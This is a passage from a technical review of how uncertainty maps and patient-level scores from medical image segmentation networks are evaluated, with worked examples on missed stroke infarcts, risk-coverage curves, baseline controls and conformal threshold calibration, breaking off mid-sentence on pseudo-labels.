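| Whole-brain mean | Average the uncertainty over all brain voxels |
| Predicted-lesion mean | Average only over the voxels in the network's mask |
| Dilated mean | Expand the mask by a few voxels, then average inside it |
| Distance-weighted mean | Average over the brain, giving less weight to voxels far from the mask's edge |
| Mask disagreement | 1 minus the average overlap between the ensemble's mask and each member's mask |
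| Pairwise Dice | Average Dice over every pair of members' masks |

The first four summarise an uncertainty map. Mask disagreement and pairwise Dice use several masks of the same scan and no map, so they cannot be computed for a model that produces no masks, such as the one that produced the $\sigma$ map in the 2019 stroke study.

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* gives a typical distance weight. A voxel at distance $d$ from the edge of the predicted mask has the weight

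$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 \times 5^2}\right)$$

with distances in voxels. The weight is 1 at the edge, 0.61 at 5 voxels and only 0.01 at 15, so in practice this score describes a band around the mask.

Mask disagreement measures overlap by intersection over union, the volume two masks share divided by the total volume they cover together. Pairwise Dice, which five networks give for ten pairs of masks, is a confidence score, so low values are the warning.

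### Why the whole-brain mean follows lesion size

Suppose a network segments two spherical infarcts, one with a radius of 10 mm and the other with a radius of 30 mm, each in a brain of 1,300 millilitres. It outlines both well, with an entropy of 0.6 bits in the outer 2 mm of each lesion and zero everywhere else.

| | Small infarct | Large infarct |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 4.2 ml | 113 ml |
| Volume of the uncertain rim | 2.0 ml | 21 ml |
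| Whole-brain mean | 0.0009 bits | 0.0098 bits |
| Predicted-lesion mean | 0.29 bits | 0.11 bits |

The whole-brain mean is ten times higher for the large infarct because a large lesion has more edge. If the network were completely unsure about the small infarct and gave every voxel in it the maximum entropy of 1 bit, that patient's whole-brain mean would rise to 0.0032. This is still only a third of the score for the large, well-outlined infarct, so a hospital that used this score would send the wrong patient for review.

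The predicted-lesion mean has the opposite bias, because the rim makes up 49% of the small sphere but only 19% of the large one. This bias does less harm, since small lesions do tend to have lower Dice, but it means that such a score can look good partly because it measures size.

### A lesion outside the mask

Scores that concentrate on the mask cannot reveal a lesion that the network missed entirely. In the running example, the predicted-lesion mean would be the same if the missed second infarct did not exist. Dilating the mask by 5 voxels helps only if the infarct lies within 5 voxels of the mask. If the network marks no lesion, which is the worst result for a patient with a stroke, there are no voxels to average.

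Comparing masks helps only when the networks disagree. If all five members miss the infarct, their masks are identical there. Suppose instead that two members give it a probability near 1 and the other three give it a probability near 0. The mean is 0.4, so the ensemble's mask still leaves it out, but the whole infarct stands out on the voxel map with a predictive entropy of 0.97 bits. If the five members agree on every voxel of the main lesion, mean pairwise Dice falls only from 1 to 0.97, because six of the ten pairs have a Dice of 0.95 and the other four have a Dice of 1. Ordinary disagreement about the main lesion's rim could easily lower it more.

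Here the map contains a clear warning that barely affects the patient score. A system could preserve the warning by grouping the uncertain voxels outside the mask into connected regions and listing each region separately.

### The risk-coverage curve

A patient score is useful if reviewing the patients with the highest uncertainty leaves few bad masks among the rest. The risk-coverage curve measures this. Researchers sort the patients by uncertainty, keep the most certain share (the coverage) and calculate the error rate among them (the risk).

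Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have bad masks. It refers the 200 most uncertain cases to an expert, and these include 70 of the bad masks. That leaves 30 bad masks among the 800 patients not referred, or 3.75%. The table adds other invented points on the same curve.

| Patients referred | Coverage | Bad masks caught | Bad masks left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
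| 100 | 90% | 45 | 55 | 6.1% |
| 200 | 80% | 70 | 30 | 3.75% |
| 400 | 60% | 90 | 10 | 1.7% |

Referring 200 patients at random would catch about 20 bad masks and leave the risk at 10%. A perfect score would reduce the risk to zero after 100 referrals. Of the 200 patients the actual score refers, 130 have good masks, and referring the next 200 finds only 20 more bad ones. The 3.75% risk applies only to patients who skip review, and the results for referred patients depend on what the reviewer does.

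The curve also depends on which masks count as bad. Many studies count a mask as bad if its Dice is below a cut-off such as 0.7. The patient with the missed infarct has a Dice of 0.83, so their mask would count as a success, and a score with a perfect risk-coverage curve would not flag them for referral. A stroke study would do better to count any mask that misses a whole lesion as bad, whatever its Dice.

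Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, prefer to avoid a cut-off. They use 1 − Dice as each patient's risk, average it over the patients kept, and take the area under the resulting curve (AURC). For $N$ patients in order from most to least certain, with risks $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(N)}$, a simple version is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{(j)}\right)$$

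A lower AURC is better. Zenk and colleagues explain its advantage over rank correlation with four patients whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the ranking lowers the rank correlation exactly as much as swapping the last two, although the first swap puts a poor mask ahead of the only good one. By the formula above, the AURC is 0.335 for the correct order, 0.336 with the last two swapped and 0.435 with the first two swapped.

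AURC also improves with a better segmentation network, because good masks lower the risk at every coverage. This makes it suitable for a hospital choosing a complete system. But a fair comparison of two uncertainty scores requires the same masks for both, as Zenk and colleagues point out.

### Averaging inside the tumour

The glioma study tested the four averages on real patients. Its network outlines brain tumours on four types of MRI and predicts three tumour characteristics. The researchers trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 from two other public collections, using 30 dropout passes per case.

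Mean uncertainty over the whole brain had almost no relation to Dice. Mean uncertainty over the predicted tumour had the strongest and most stable negative correlation with Dice, so higher uncertainty went with worse masks. Dilating the tumour region by 5 voxels, or weighting by distance from its edge, did nearly as well at low dropout rates but worse at high ones.

The researchers then counted masks with a Dice of 0.70 or less as failures and compared dropout with two kinds of ensemble. They calculated AUROC across patients instead of voxels.

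| Method | Share of failures | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision / share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 17% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 4.95 |
| Ensemble of five | 13% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.91 |
| Ensemble of five with dropout | 12% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 6.37 |

Dropout has a much higher average precision than the plain ensemble, mostly because it has more failures to find, about 40 in 236 cases against 31 for the ensemble. Relative to the share of failures, the two scores are almost equal, and the confidence intervals overlap. The ensemble seems the better choice because it produces fewer bad masks.

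An AUROC of 0.95 is impressive for a simple average, but probably a little optimistic. The researchers appear to have chosen both the dropout rate and the tumour-region average using the same 236 cases. Gliomas also suit this score, since most patients have one large mass that a network is unlikely to miss. Stroke patients with several separate infarcts are a harder test.

### A composite score that did not consistently help

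The same study asked whether uncertainty about the tumour's outline could help identify errors in the three other predictions: whether the tumour has an IDH mutation, whether it has lost parts of chromosomes 1p and 19q, and its grade. It combined two normalised uncertainties into a trust score:

$$\text{Trust} = 1 - \left(\alpha\, U_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, U_{\text{seg}}\right)$$

$U_{\text{class}}$ is the uncertainty of the prediction itself, and $U_{\text{seg}}$ is the uncertainty of the segmentation. The weight $\alpha$ is the lift of $U_{\text{class}}$ divided by the sum of both lifts, where lift is average precision divided by the error rate.

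| Prediction | Error rate | Average precision, $U_{\text{class}}$ alone | Average precision, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1p/19q loss | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Tumour grade | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The trust score did better on one prediction and worse on two, with overlapping confidence intervals throughout. The weighting may partly explain this. For IDH mutation, segmentation uncertainty had a lift of 1.68, against 2.37 for the other signal, so it received 41% of the weight. A random number, with a lift of 1, would still have received 30%. A weighting that gave uninformative signals zero weight would test the idea more fairly.

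The result concerns errors in classifying the tumour. The study did not test whether the trust score finds bad masks.

### Multiple sclerosis at three scales

Multiple sclerosis is a harder case for patient scores, because a typical scan contains dozens of small lesions. Molchanova and colleagues used data from 334 patients, 294 of them in the test sets, and trained ensembles of five networks with two network designs.

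For whole patients, they sorted the test scans by uncertainty and replaced the Dice of the most uncertain ones with 1, as if an expert had corrected them perfectly. They recalculated the average Dice as they replaced more scans. The area under the resulting curve is higher when the scans with bad masks have the highest uncertainty. The table gives the areas, in per cent, for nnU-Net, the stronger design.

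| Test scans | Patients | Random order | Whole-brain mean entropy | Mask disagreement | Ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 33 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| Ljubljana and Lausanne | 99 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Basel | 162 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 86.2 |

Whole-brain entropy did worse than a random order on all three test sets. It rose strongly with total lesion volume, as expected from the two-sphere example, and patients with more lesion tissue tend to have higher Dice. Jungo and colleagues had already seen similar behaviour in brain tumours. Mask disagreement closed 73% to 87% of the gap between a random order and the ideal one.

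The rank correlation between mask disagreement and Dice was between −0.74 and −0.87 on these sets. Molchanova and colleagues also tested 110 people with white matter hyperintensities, where the correlation stayed at −0.83 for the simpler design but weakened to −0.46 for nnU-Net. Mask disagreement was also lower in patients with a high lesion volume, so lesion volume may explain some of its correlation with Dice. A hospital could estimate that volume from a single mask without an ensemble.

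For single lesions, the score is the disagreement between a lesion in the ensemble's mask and its closest match in each member's mask. Here it did little better than the mean entropy inside the lesion. With nnU-Net on the Basel scans, the area under the curve for finding false lesions was 93.3 for disagreement, 93.2 for mean entropy and 88.6 for a random order.

The choice of formula mattered more for lesions than for voxels. Expected entropy was among the best measures for finding wrong voxels on the Basel scans, but when averaged over each lesion, it was the worst of the tested measures for finding false lesions. With the simpler design, its area was 78.7, compared with 82.3 for predictive entropy.

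Only lesions that the network marked have these lesion scores. On the Basel scans, nnU-Net had an average lesion precision of 0.80 and a lesion F1 score of 0.56. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the network found roughly 43% of the lesions. This conversion is approximate because both figures are averages over patients. More than half of the real lesions would have no lesion score. The voxel map sometimes showed high uncertainty at missed lesions, but Molchanova and colleagues note that the lesion map loses this information completely.

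### Pairwise Dice in a wider comparison

Agreement between masks also performed best in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark, which covered MRI of brain tumours, the heart and the prostate, and CT of lungs with Covid-19 and kidneys with tumours. Most of the test sets included a realistic change, such as an unfamiliar scanner or hospital.

The benchmark compared several ways of turning a map into a score. One ignored a band around the predicted boundary, where uncertainty is high even in good masks. Another divided the image into small patches and used the least confident one. Two others used a regression model to predict Dice from features of the map. The benchmark also included methods that need no map, such as a detector of unusual images and a network that predicts Dice from the scan and its mask.

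Pairwise Dice between ensemble members consistently performed best, and Zenk and colleagues recommend it as a baseline. This result is useful because, once the ensemble exists, the score can be computed without extra training and without choosing a region or entropy formula.

It also has an advantage in this test because the main measure of failure was 1 − Dice, which is the same kind of quantity as the score and responds to lesion size in a similar way. A small missed lesion barely changes either one. None of the datasets covers stroke, and the benchmark did not score detection of individual missed lesions.

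Pairwise Dice, the best general warning about a patient's mask so far, does not use the uncertainty map. The map's more distinctive contribution should be to show where the problem is, especially outside the mask.

### Small lesions and stroke lesions in white matter

Philps, Valdes Hernandez and colleagues (2024) looked for this contribution in *Uncertainty quantification for White Matter Hyperintensity segmentation detects silent failures*. They compared eight methods for segmenting white matter hyperintensities, training on scans from 250 people in studies of ageing and mild stroke. The strongest segmentation method was an ensemble of stochastic segmentation networks, which sample whole masks.

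In selected examples, this ensemble's map highlighted entire clusters of small hyperintensities that were missing from its mask. Stroke lesions can look like hyperintensities, and in one patient the ensemble wrongly marked part of a stroke lesion as a hyperintensity. Its map showed high uncertainty across the whole lesion, while the entropy map from a single ordinary network was high only along the edge.

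Stroke lesions whose position or shape was unusual for a hyperintensity were not marked, and their voxels had low uncertainty. Leaving them out is correct for a hyperintensity mask, but the uncertainty map is therefore not a general detector of damaged tissue, which would need a separate stroke label.

Philps and colleagues set each method's uncertainty threshold so that all the maps overlapped equally with the segmentation errors on scans from the training group. With every method, 30% to 50% of lesions were silent failures, meaning that neither the segmentation mask nor the uncertainty map covered them adequately. Lowering the threshold flagged more of these lesions but also many correctly labelled voxels.

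However, most of the lesions filled fewer than 10 voxels of 3 cubic millimetres each, or under 0.03 millilitres. The missed infarct in the running example measures 1.5 millilitres, about 50 times that limit, so this failure rate should not be applied directly to it.

Philps and colleagues also tried to detect whole masks with a Dice of 0.57 or less. They measured the volume and number of marked regions at several distances from the brain's ventricles, took the same measurements from the uncertainty map, and recorded how much the measurements varied across ten sampled masks. A logistic regression model used these features to predict which masks were poor.

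Features from the ensemble of stochastic networks improved the detection of poor masks on 60 scans from an unseen dataset. Features from a probabilistic U-Net did not, although its voxel map was better by one measure, the overlap between uncertainty and errors (0.50 against 0.46 for the ensemble). The ensemble's features likely helped because its sampled masks varied more in volume. All the methods overestimated lesion volume in people with little disease, but only methods with varied samples also produced some masks with a much smaller volume, and this spread could be used to detect the problem.

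### Locating errors by region

Flagging a region is a natural compromise between flagging a voxel, which is too small to review, and flagging a patient, which leaves the reader to search the whole scan. *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation of 3D MRI* (Ruckli, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hip cartilage and the labrum, the rim of tissue around the hip socket. The study used 100 scans, with 60 for training, 15 for choosing settings and 25 for testing.

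Their method works in four steps:

1. An algorithm divides the scan into supervoxels, small 3D regions of similar brightness whose borders also follow the predicted mask.
2. The method averages the ensemble's entropy within each region.
3. It adds or removes each region from the mask and records how much clinical measurements, such as cartilage volume, would change.
4. A logistic model combines the uncertainty with these changes into a risk score, and the regions with the highest scores go first for correction.

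Ruckli and colleagues simulated the corrections by copying labels from a version of the mask whose larger errors had been fixed using the expert tracing. In test scans with below-average Dice, the average relative error in the clinical measurements was 8.1%. Correcting the top 50 regions voxel by voxel reduced it to 2.3%. Giving each region a single label, which would be much quicker for a reader, reduced it to 3.8%. When ten regions were corrected, the two approaches gave similar errors, 5.9% voxel by voxel and 6.7% with single labels.

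Most of the benefit came from averaging uncertainty over well-chosen regions. Adding the effect on clinical measurements mainly helped with the first ten corrections. The averaging also seems to have made up for poor calibration, because the ranking of the regions was still useful. The network's probabilities matched the overall error rate well, but they were a poor guide to the larger errors that remained after the researchers excluded small boundary differences.

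For stroke, the same approach could turn scattered uncertain voxels into one region for a radiologist to accept or reject. But the third step applies only to regions that touch the predicted structure, so a separate infarct that the network missed would get no extra priority for its clinical importance. It would move up the list only if its voxels were uncertain.

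## Choosing baselines and thresholds before seeing the test results

An uncertainty map's score needs a baseline for comparison. In the first section's stroke example, the map flags 1,500 voxels and catches 700 of the network's 1,000 errors. Suppose a band of 1,500 voxels along the edge of the predicted mask, which anyone could draw, catches 650. The map then catches only 50 more errors than the band, and none of those 50 lie in the missed infarct.

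Researchers should choose the baselines and the threshold before they look at the test results. Otherwise they can keep adjusting both until the uncertainty map outperforms the baselines.

### Five simple controls

| Control | How to build it | What a map that beats it must be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw intensity | Use the brightness of each voxel in the normalised scan | More than marking bright tissue |
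| Distance from the boundary | Give each voxel a value that falls with distance from the edge of the predicted mask | More than outlining the mask |
| Softmax entropy | Compute the entropy of one ordinary pass through the network | More than a single pass can do |
| Predicted lesion volume | Measure the mask, giving one number per patient | More than measuring lesion size |
| Shuffled map | Align another patient's uncertainty map to this patient's brain | Responding to this patient, and not only to places where networks often fail |

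The softmax control takes almost no extra computation once the network has made its mask, because softmax is the network's last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities. It is probably the hardest control for a dropout or ensemble map to beat, since the control and the map both come from the same kind of network. For a generative map, raw intensity may be the more revealing control, because a generator trained on healthy scans could be responding mainly to brightness.

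A patient's own map should easily outscore the shuffled map, because most errors lie around the patient's own lesion, where another patient's map will usually be low. But if maps are high around the ventricles in every patient, and the network often makes mistakes there, they could score fairly well with no information about the individual patient. Only shuffling would reveal this directly.

Predicted lesion volume is the same for every voxel in a scan, so it can serve as a baseline only for patient-level scores. Researchers should use patients outside the test set to decide whether large or small predicted lesions are more likely to be wrong.

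The map and the control should also flag the same number of voxels in each patient. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* includes a control that flags exactly as many pixels in each image as the method under test, so the two differ only in where they place the flags. Matching only the average across patients is weaker, because one method may place most of its flags in a few bad scans.

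### How much the evaluation decides

Even with good controls, small choices in the evaluation can determine which map ranks first. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, measured this effect for four anomaly detectors built from the same collection of healthy T2-weighted MRI scans. REFLECT, UCCD and cDDPM rely on differences between a scan and a generated healthy version of it, while AnomalyDINO compares patches of the scan with patches from healthy brains. The researchers tested all four on 312 patients with brain tumours and used another 24 patients to set thresholds.

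The study scored each map against the tumour outline. It had no segmentation network whose errors a map could flag, so its results concern lesion detection.

Each detector went through 15,552 evaluation pipelines, each of which a researcher could reasonably defend. The pipelines cover every combination of two scored regions, three ways to set the threshold, four limits on false-positive volume, three kinds of clean-up, three definitions of a lesion, four rules for counting a lesion as found, three ways of averaging and six metrics.

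The largest single effect came from a mistake in reading cDDPM's stored maps. The researchers initially read two axes in the wrong order and ignored how the maps had been cropped, which gave a voxel AUROC (here, the probability that a tumour voxel scores higher than a healthy one) of 0.583. Correcting the mistake raised it to 0.873 and raised Dice by 0.520. The slice-level AUROC, which measures only whether slices with tumour score higher than slices without, changed by 0.112. A similar mistake with REFLECT lowered voxel AUROC from 0.936 to 0.616, while the slice-level score stayed at 0.915.

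The slice-level score is so insensitive because it uses the highest value in each slice, which still counts after positions within the slice are scrambled. It is also a weak test of detection, since a score based only on the amount of brain in each slice reached an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.887 to 0.907 for the three better detectors. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee therefore added a version of the shuffled control that replaced each patient's slice scores with those of patients who had similar brain areas. All four detectors beat this control, so they did respond to the individual patient.

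The threshold produced a subtler problem. The researchers chose each detector's threshold so that false positives averaged at most 20 ml on the 24 validation patients. The same thresholds gave different volumes on the test patients:

| | UCCD | cDDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-positive volume on test patients | 18.9 ml | 12.9 ml |
| Dice at the validation threshold | 0.539 | 0.519 |
| Change in Dice with a threshold that gives 20 ml on test patients | +0.002 | +0.023 |
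| Dice at equal false-positive volume | 0.541 | 0.542 |

UCCD's advantage of 0.020 over cDDPM was statistically significant at the validation thresholds but disappeared when the two methods' masks had equal volume. The advantage arose because cDDPM's threshold was too strict. A hospital using these thresholds would get better masks from UCCD, but this doesn't show that UCCD produces a better map.

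A limit on the average also allows large differences between patients. With a nominal limit of 20 ml, 16% to 30% of patients had more than 20 ml of false positives, depending on the detector, and the worst cases had 210 to 604 ml.

The choice of detector explained 95% of the variance in voxel AUROC across the pipelines and 77% in Dice, but only 14% in lesion sensitivity, the share of lesions found. Lesion sensitivity depended much more on how a lesion was defined and the rule for counting it as found. REFLECT found 287 lesions, which is 61% of the 472 connected regions of at least 50 cubic millimetres, or 5% of all 5,473 regions, most of which are tiny fragments.

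No detector found more than 12 of the 165 "small" lesions (under 17.4 ml) with its threshold set on the validation data for the 20 ml limit. The median infarct in Roca and colleagues' stroke cohort would also count as small. Fresh infarcts on DWI may be easier to find than small tumour regions on T2, but this result still suggests that a 1.5 ml infarct would be hard to detect.

Clean-up can make this worse while improving Dice. Deleting a connected piece of a mask with Dice $D$ raises the score whenever less than $D/2$ of that piece is true lesion. At the running example's Dice of 0.83, the limit is about 41%. Deleting a small lesion along with the larger patch of false positives around it can therefore raise Dice. In MIRTO, a clean-up step raised Dice at equal false-positive volume for three of the four detectors but reduced the share of lesions found for all four.

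### Does raw brightness do as well?

*Deep Generative Models in the Real-World* (Chen, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2018) compares several autoencoder-based detectors with a much simpler mixture model, which estimates how probable a pixel's brightness is at its position in the brain. The table gives the best value for each kind of detector.

| | Tumours, AUROC | Tumours, Dice | Old strokes, AUROC | Old strokes, Dice |
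|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder-based detectors | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mixture model | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The simple model did better in three of the four comparisons, helped by the anatomical knowledge built into its design. The Dice scores are upper limits, because the researchers tried hundreds of thresholds on the test images and kept the best result.

Meissen and colleagues later showed that an even simpler method could beat several learned detectors. They applied a threshold to FLAIR, an MRI sequence that suppresses the signal from free fluid. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion* (2023) explains that this works well because tumours and white-matter lesions look brighter than the surrounding tissue on FLAIR. In *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, thresholding had the second-best Dice score for brain tumours on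 FLAIR, ahead of advanced diffusion methods.

MIRTO's results are mixed. At equal false-positive volume, all four detectors had higher Dice scores than T2 intensity, and at 20 ml the three stronger ones led by at least 0.44. This is unsurprising because normal fluid is also bright on T2. FLAIR intensity had a higher voxel AUROC than those three when the researchers averaged over patients, but a lower one when they pooled voxels from all patients. Its Dice score was never higher than theirs.

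This is probably because brightness has no common scale across patients. Suppose tumour voxels have a normalised brightness of 2.5 in one patient, where healthy voxels reach 2.0, and 4 in another, where healthy voxels reach 3. Brightness separates tumour from healthy tissue perfectly within each patient, but any threshold low enough to catch the first patient's tumour also flags healthy tissue in the second.

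The findings don't really conflict, because brightness is a strong baseline where lesions are bright, but one threshold may not suit every patient. MIRTO gave its detectors only T2 scans, so it doesn't show how they would compare with FLAIR intensity if they were given FLAIR too. Fresh infarcts are bright on DWI, so stroke studies need DWI intensity as a control. The 2019 study included it, and $\sigma$ did better, though only at finding lesions.

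### Which lessons apply to error maps

MIRTO's ranking of the detectors does not apply to detecting a network's errors. The median tumour in its test set was a large target, at 92 ml, whereas a good network makes few errors, mostly along an edge. The stable ranking by voxel AUROC may not apply either, because error AUROC depends heavily on which voxels are scored.

The procedural lessons do apply to error maps, since researchers must align them, threshold them and count their results in the same way. Alignment matters especially when a generative model and a segmentation network preprocess the scan differently. As a quick check, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee suggest counting the patients whose voxel AUROC is below 0.5. When cDDPM's axes were swapped, 24% of patients fell below that value. For error maps, this check should cover the whole brain, because a correctly aligned map can score below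 0.5 inside the lesion masks.

Studies should compare two uncertainty maps at the same actual volume of false alarms. A study that counts missed lesions must state the minimum lesion size and how much of a lesion the map must flag to count as detecting it. *Region-aware error triage* ignores regions under 25 pixels and counts any other region as detected if the map flags at least 10% of its area. It then repeats the analysis with stricter rules.

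### Setting the threshold on separate patients

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* points out that many studies choose the threshold that works best on the test scans, which typically contain a single type of lesion. In a clinic, this would be like knowing the patient's condition before running the detector. The paper's own benchmark used separate validation scans to choose the threshold.

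No standard correction can undo the effect of tuning on the test set. In MIRTO, replacing thresholds set on the validation data with ones matched on the test data raised Dice by 0.02 to 0.07 for REFLECT and cDDPM at limits of 5 to 20 ml, but hardly changed it for UCCD.

A safer design splits the patients into four groups. Researchers fit the network on the training group, then use the validation group to choose the entropy formula, the smoothing and the other design settings. They use the calibration group only to set the threshold. They then freeze the system and evaluate it on the test group.

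Split-conformal calibration is a way to use the third group that comes with a guarantee. For an uncertainty map, it could work as follows:

1. State what the map must do for one patient, such as flag at least 80% of the network's wrong voxels.
2. For each calibration patient, find the highest threshold that achieves this. That is the patient's score.
3. Rank the $n$ scores from highest to lowest.
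4. For a target of $1-\alpha$, use the score at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 24 calibration patients and a target of 90%, $25 \times 0.9 = 22.5$, which rounds up to 23, so the rule uses the 23rd-highest score, which is the second lowest. If the two lowest scores are 0.14 and 0.22 bits, the hospital flags every voxel with an entropy of at least 0.22 bits.

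If a new patient joins the 24, there are 25 possible positions in the ranking, each equally likely. The threshold fails only if the new patient ranks in one of the last two, so the chance of success is 23/25, or 92%. This result doesn't require the map to be accurate or the scores to follow any particular distribution.

Conformal calibration requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 25 patients is equally probable. A change of scanner can break this assumption, and so can calibrating the threshold on severe strokes and then using it on mild ones. Repeated scans of one patient can't count as several patients. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* also warns that conformal calibration needs a fairly large set of scans similar to those it will later be used on.

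Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images*, apply the same ranking rule to lesion probabilities, so that calibration changes the mask itself. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, five networks missed 49% to 58% of kidney lesion voxels on average. Tan and colleagues then calibrated the cut-off so that at least 80% of patients should have no more than 10% of their lesion voxels missed, and the average fell to between 4.7% and 6.5%. Such a low cut-off also enlarges the mask, which may then contain much more healthy tissue.

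### What 24 patients can guarantee

The 92% is an average over all the sets of 24 patients a hospital might have drawn. A hospital has only one set, so its threshold may work for fewer than 90% of future patients.

To see how often, consider the 10% of all patients with the lowest scores. The threshold is the second-lowest calibration score, so it is too high if no more than one of the 24 calibration patients comes from that group. The probability is

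$$0.9^{24} + 24 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{23} = 0.080 + 0.213 = 0.292$$

About 29% of calibration sets therefore give a true success rate below 90%. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee confirmed this with a related guarantee, a limit on each patient's false-positive volume. They drew 1,000 random calibration sets of 24 patients each. Depending on the detector, between 69.5% and 71.2% of the sets met the target, close to the 70.8% that theory predicts.

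More patients help, but not in the obvious way. The following figures come from the same theory:

| Calibration patients | Rank used | Average success rate | Sets below 90% | Success rate in the worst 2.5% of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23rd | 92.0% | 29% | 79% or less |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 43% | 81% or less |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 45% | 84% or less |

Shortfalls become more common with larger sets, because the rule rounds up less, but they also become smaller. A hospital that wants more confidence in its own set of 24 can use the lowest score instead of the second lowest, which reduces the risk of falling below 90% to $0.9^{24}$, or 8%.

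That caution can cause many false alarms. The lowest score in the example above, 0.14, could belong to the running example's stroke patient. The map flags only 70% of that patient's errors unless it also flags the missed infarct, so reaching 80% requires a threshold low enough to include the infarct's nearly certain voxels. That threshold would also flag almost 13,000 correctly labelled voxels, as calculated earlier. Under the ordinary 90% rule, the threshold stays at 0.22 and the map falls short of 80% for this patient.

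### Guarantees that can leave out a missed lesion

*Region-aware error triage* tested conformal risk control, a related method that limits an average instead of a failure rate. It set thresholds so that its error map would leave at most 20% of a network's wrong pixels unflagged on average. It used skin lesion and breast ultrasound images.

A single threshold for the whole image met the overall target but missed 31.8% of the errors away from the predicted boundary on the skin images and 36.4% on ultrasound. So many errors are near the boundary that catching them can be enough to meet the overall target. In the stroke example, a map could flag 80% of all errors and still miss 200 of the infarct's 300 voxels.

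The study then calibrated separate thresholds for pixels within five pixels of the boundary and for the rest. Missed errors away from the boundary fell to 19.3% and 20.9%. The flagged area grew by 1.6 percentage points on the skin images and 4.9 on ultrasound, to averages of 11.4% and 20.0% of the image. This increase seems reasonable for catching errors that a reader who checks only the outline would overlook, although a fifth of an image is a lot to review.

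In *CONSeg*, Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2025) used MRI from 495 patients with glioma, keeping a tenth for calibration and another tenth for testing. Their method flags a voxel if the calibrated rule accepts both labels, tumour and non-tumour, or neither. They divided each patient's flagged volume by the volume confidently marked as tumour. The ten test patients with the highest ratios had an average Dice of 0.709, compared with 0.902 for the other 39.

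That is a useful warning about poor masks, and the researchers properly chose the cut-off for the ratio on the calibration patients. But small tumours will tend to have high ratios, and the study doesn't compare the ratio with predicted volume. The guarantee also applies per voxel, not per patient. It allows the rule to exclude the true label for 0.2% of voxels, or 520 in a brain of 260,000, which is more than the whole missed infarct.

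In *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026) calibrated a range for the volume of each tumour region, using 66 patients for calibration and 73 for testing. A classifier could distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of 0.78, which should be about 0.5 if the groups are exchangeable. The researchers therefore gave more weight to calibration patients who resembled the test patients. The observed success rates were compatible with the 90% target, but with 73 patients, a 95% interval around such a rate is about 15 percentage points wide. A radiologist may be able to use a volume range to see that a mask is probably too small, but not to locate the missing tissue.

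Other conformal methods do give a location, by expanding the predicted mask until it should contain the whole tumour. Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga (2026), in *Beyond morphological dilation*, found that this works poorly when a network misses a separate part of the tumour. If a missed lesion lies 60 mm from the mask, the mask has to grow by about 60 mm to cover it. If enough calibration patients have such misses, every patient's mask gets a huge margin, which keeps the guarantee but makes the mask useless. Vargas and colleagues instead calibrated boundary errors and missed parts separately, and let the mask expand further where the network's confidence supported it. Over 100 random splits of a brain tumour dataset, this kept the guarantee and avoided the huge margins.

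## Testing the map when few scans are labelled

Every check described so far needs traced scans, and many hospitals have few of them. Pombo and colleagues designed their 2019 stroke study for this situation, and their gain in Dice was largest with fewer than 500 training scans. An uncertainty map should be most valuable when labelled scans are scarce, because the network makes more mistakes. But with few labels it is also harder to produce a map that marks those mistakes, and to test whether it does.

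### More errors and fewer patients to test on

Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results*, trained a standard 3D network on different numbers of labelled scans. For brain tumours, Dice was 0.80 with 50 labelled scans and 0.76 with 25, which means nearly a fifth more wrong voxels if the masks keep about the same volume. For the pancreas on CT, Dice was 0.66 with 12 labelled scans and 0.56 with six.

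The network's confidence also becomes less reliable. A large network can fit a few dozen masks almost perfectly and learn to output probabilities near 0 or 1. It may then give equally extreme probabilities for new patients, where it is wrong much more often. Any map computed from those probabilities will understate the uncertainty too.

Testing is also harder, because the same few traced scans must be split between training, threshold setting and evaluation. Suppose a hospital has 50 and keeps 20 for testing. If the network misses a whole lesion in one patient out of ten, the test set will contain about two such patients, and there is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that it contains none. The conformal rule from the previous section needs at least nine calibration patients for a 90% target, because with only eight the threshold would be the ninth score in ascending order, which doesn't exist.

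Reusing the training scans for calibration doesn't solve this. Ekmekci and Cetin (2025), in *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, tried it on a toy problem, filling in missing pixels in handwritten digits. Thresholds from 100 held-out images gave nearly the target success rate, while thresholds from 100 training images gave needlessly large sets of possible answers. With a segmentation network, the sets could easily be too small instead, because the few mistakes it makes on scans it has already fitted are a poor guide to its mistakes on new ones.

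### How pseudo-labels entrench a mistake

Semi-supervised methods often make up for missing masks with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as training labels for untraced scans. This can turn an early, hesitant mistake into a confident one:

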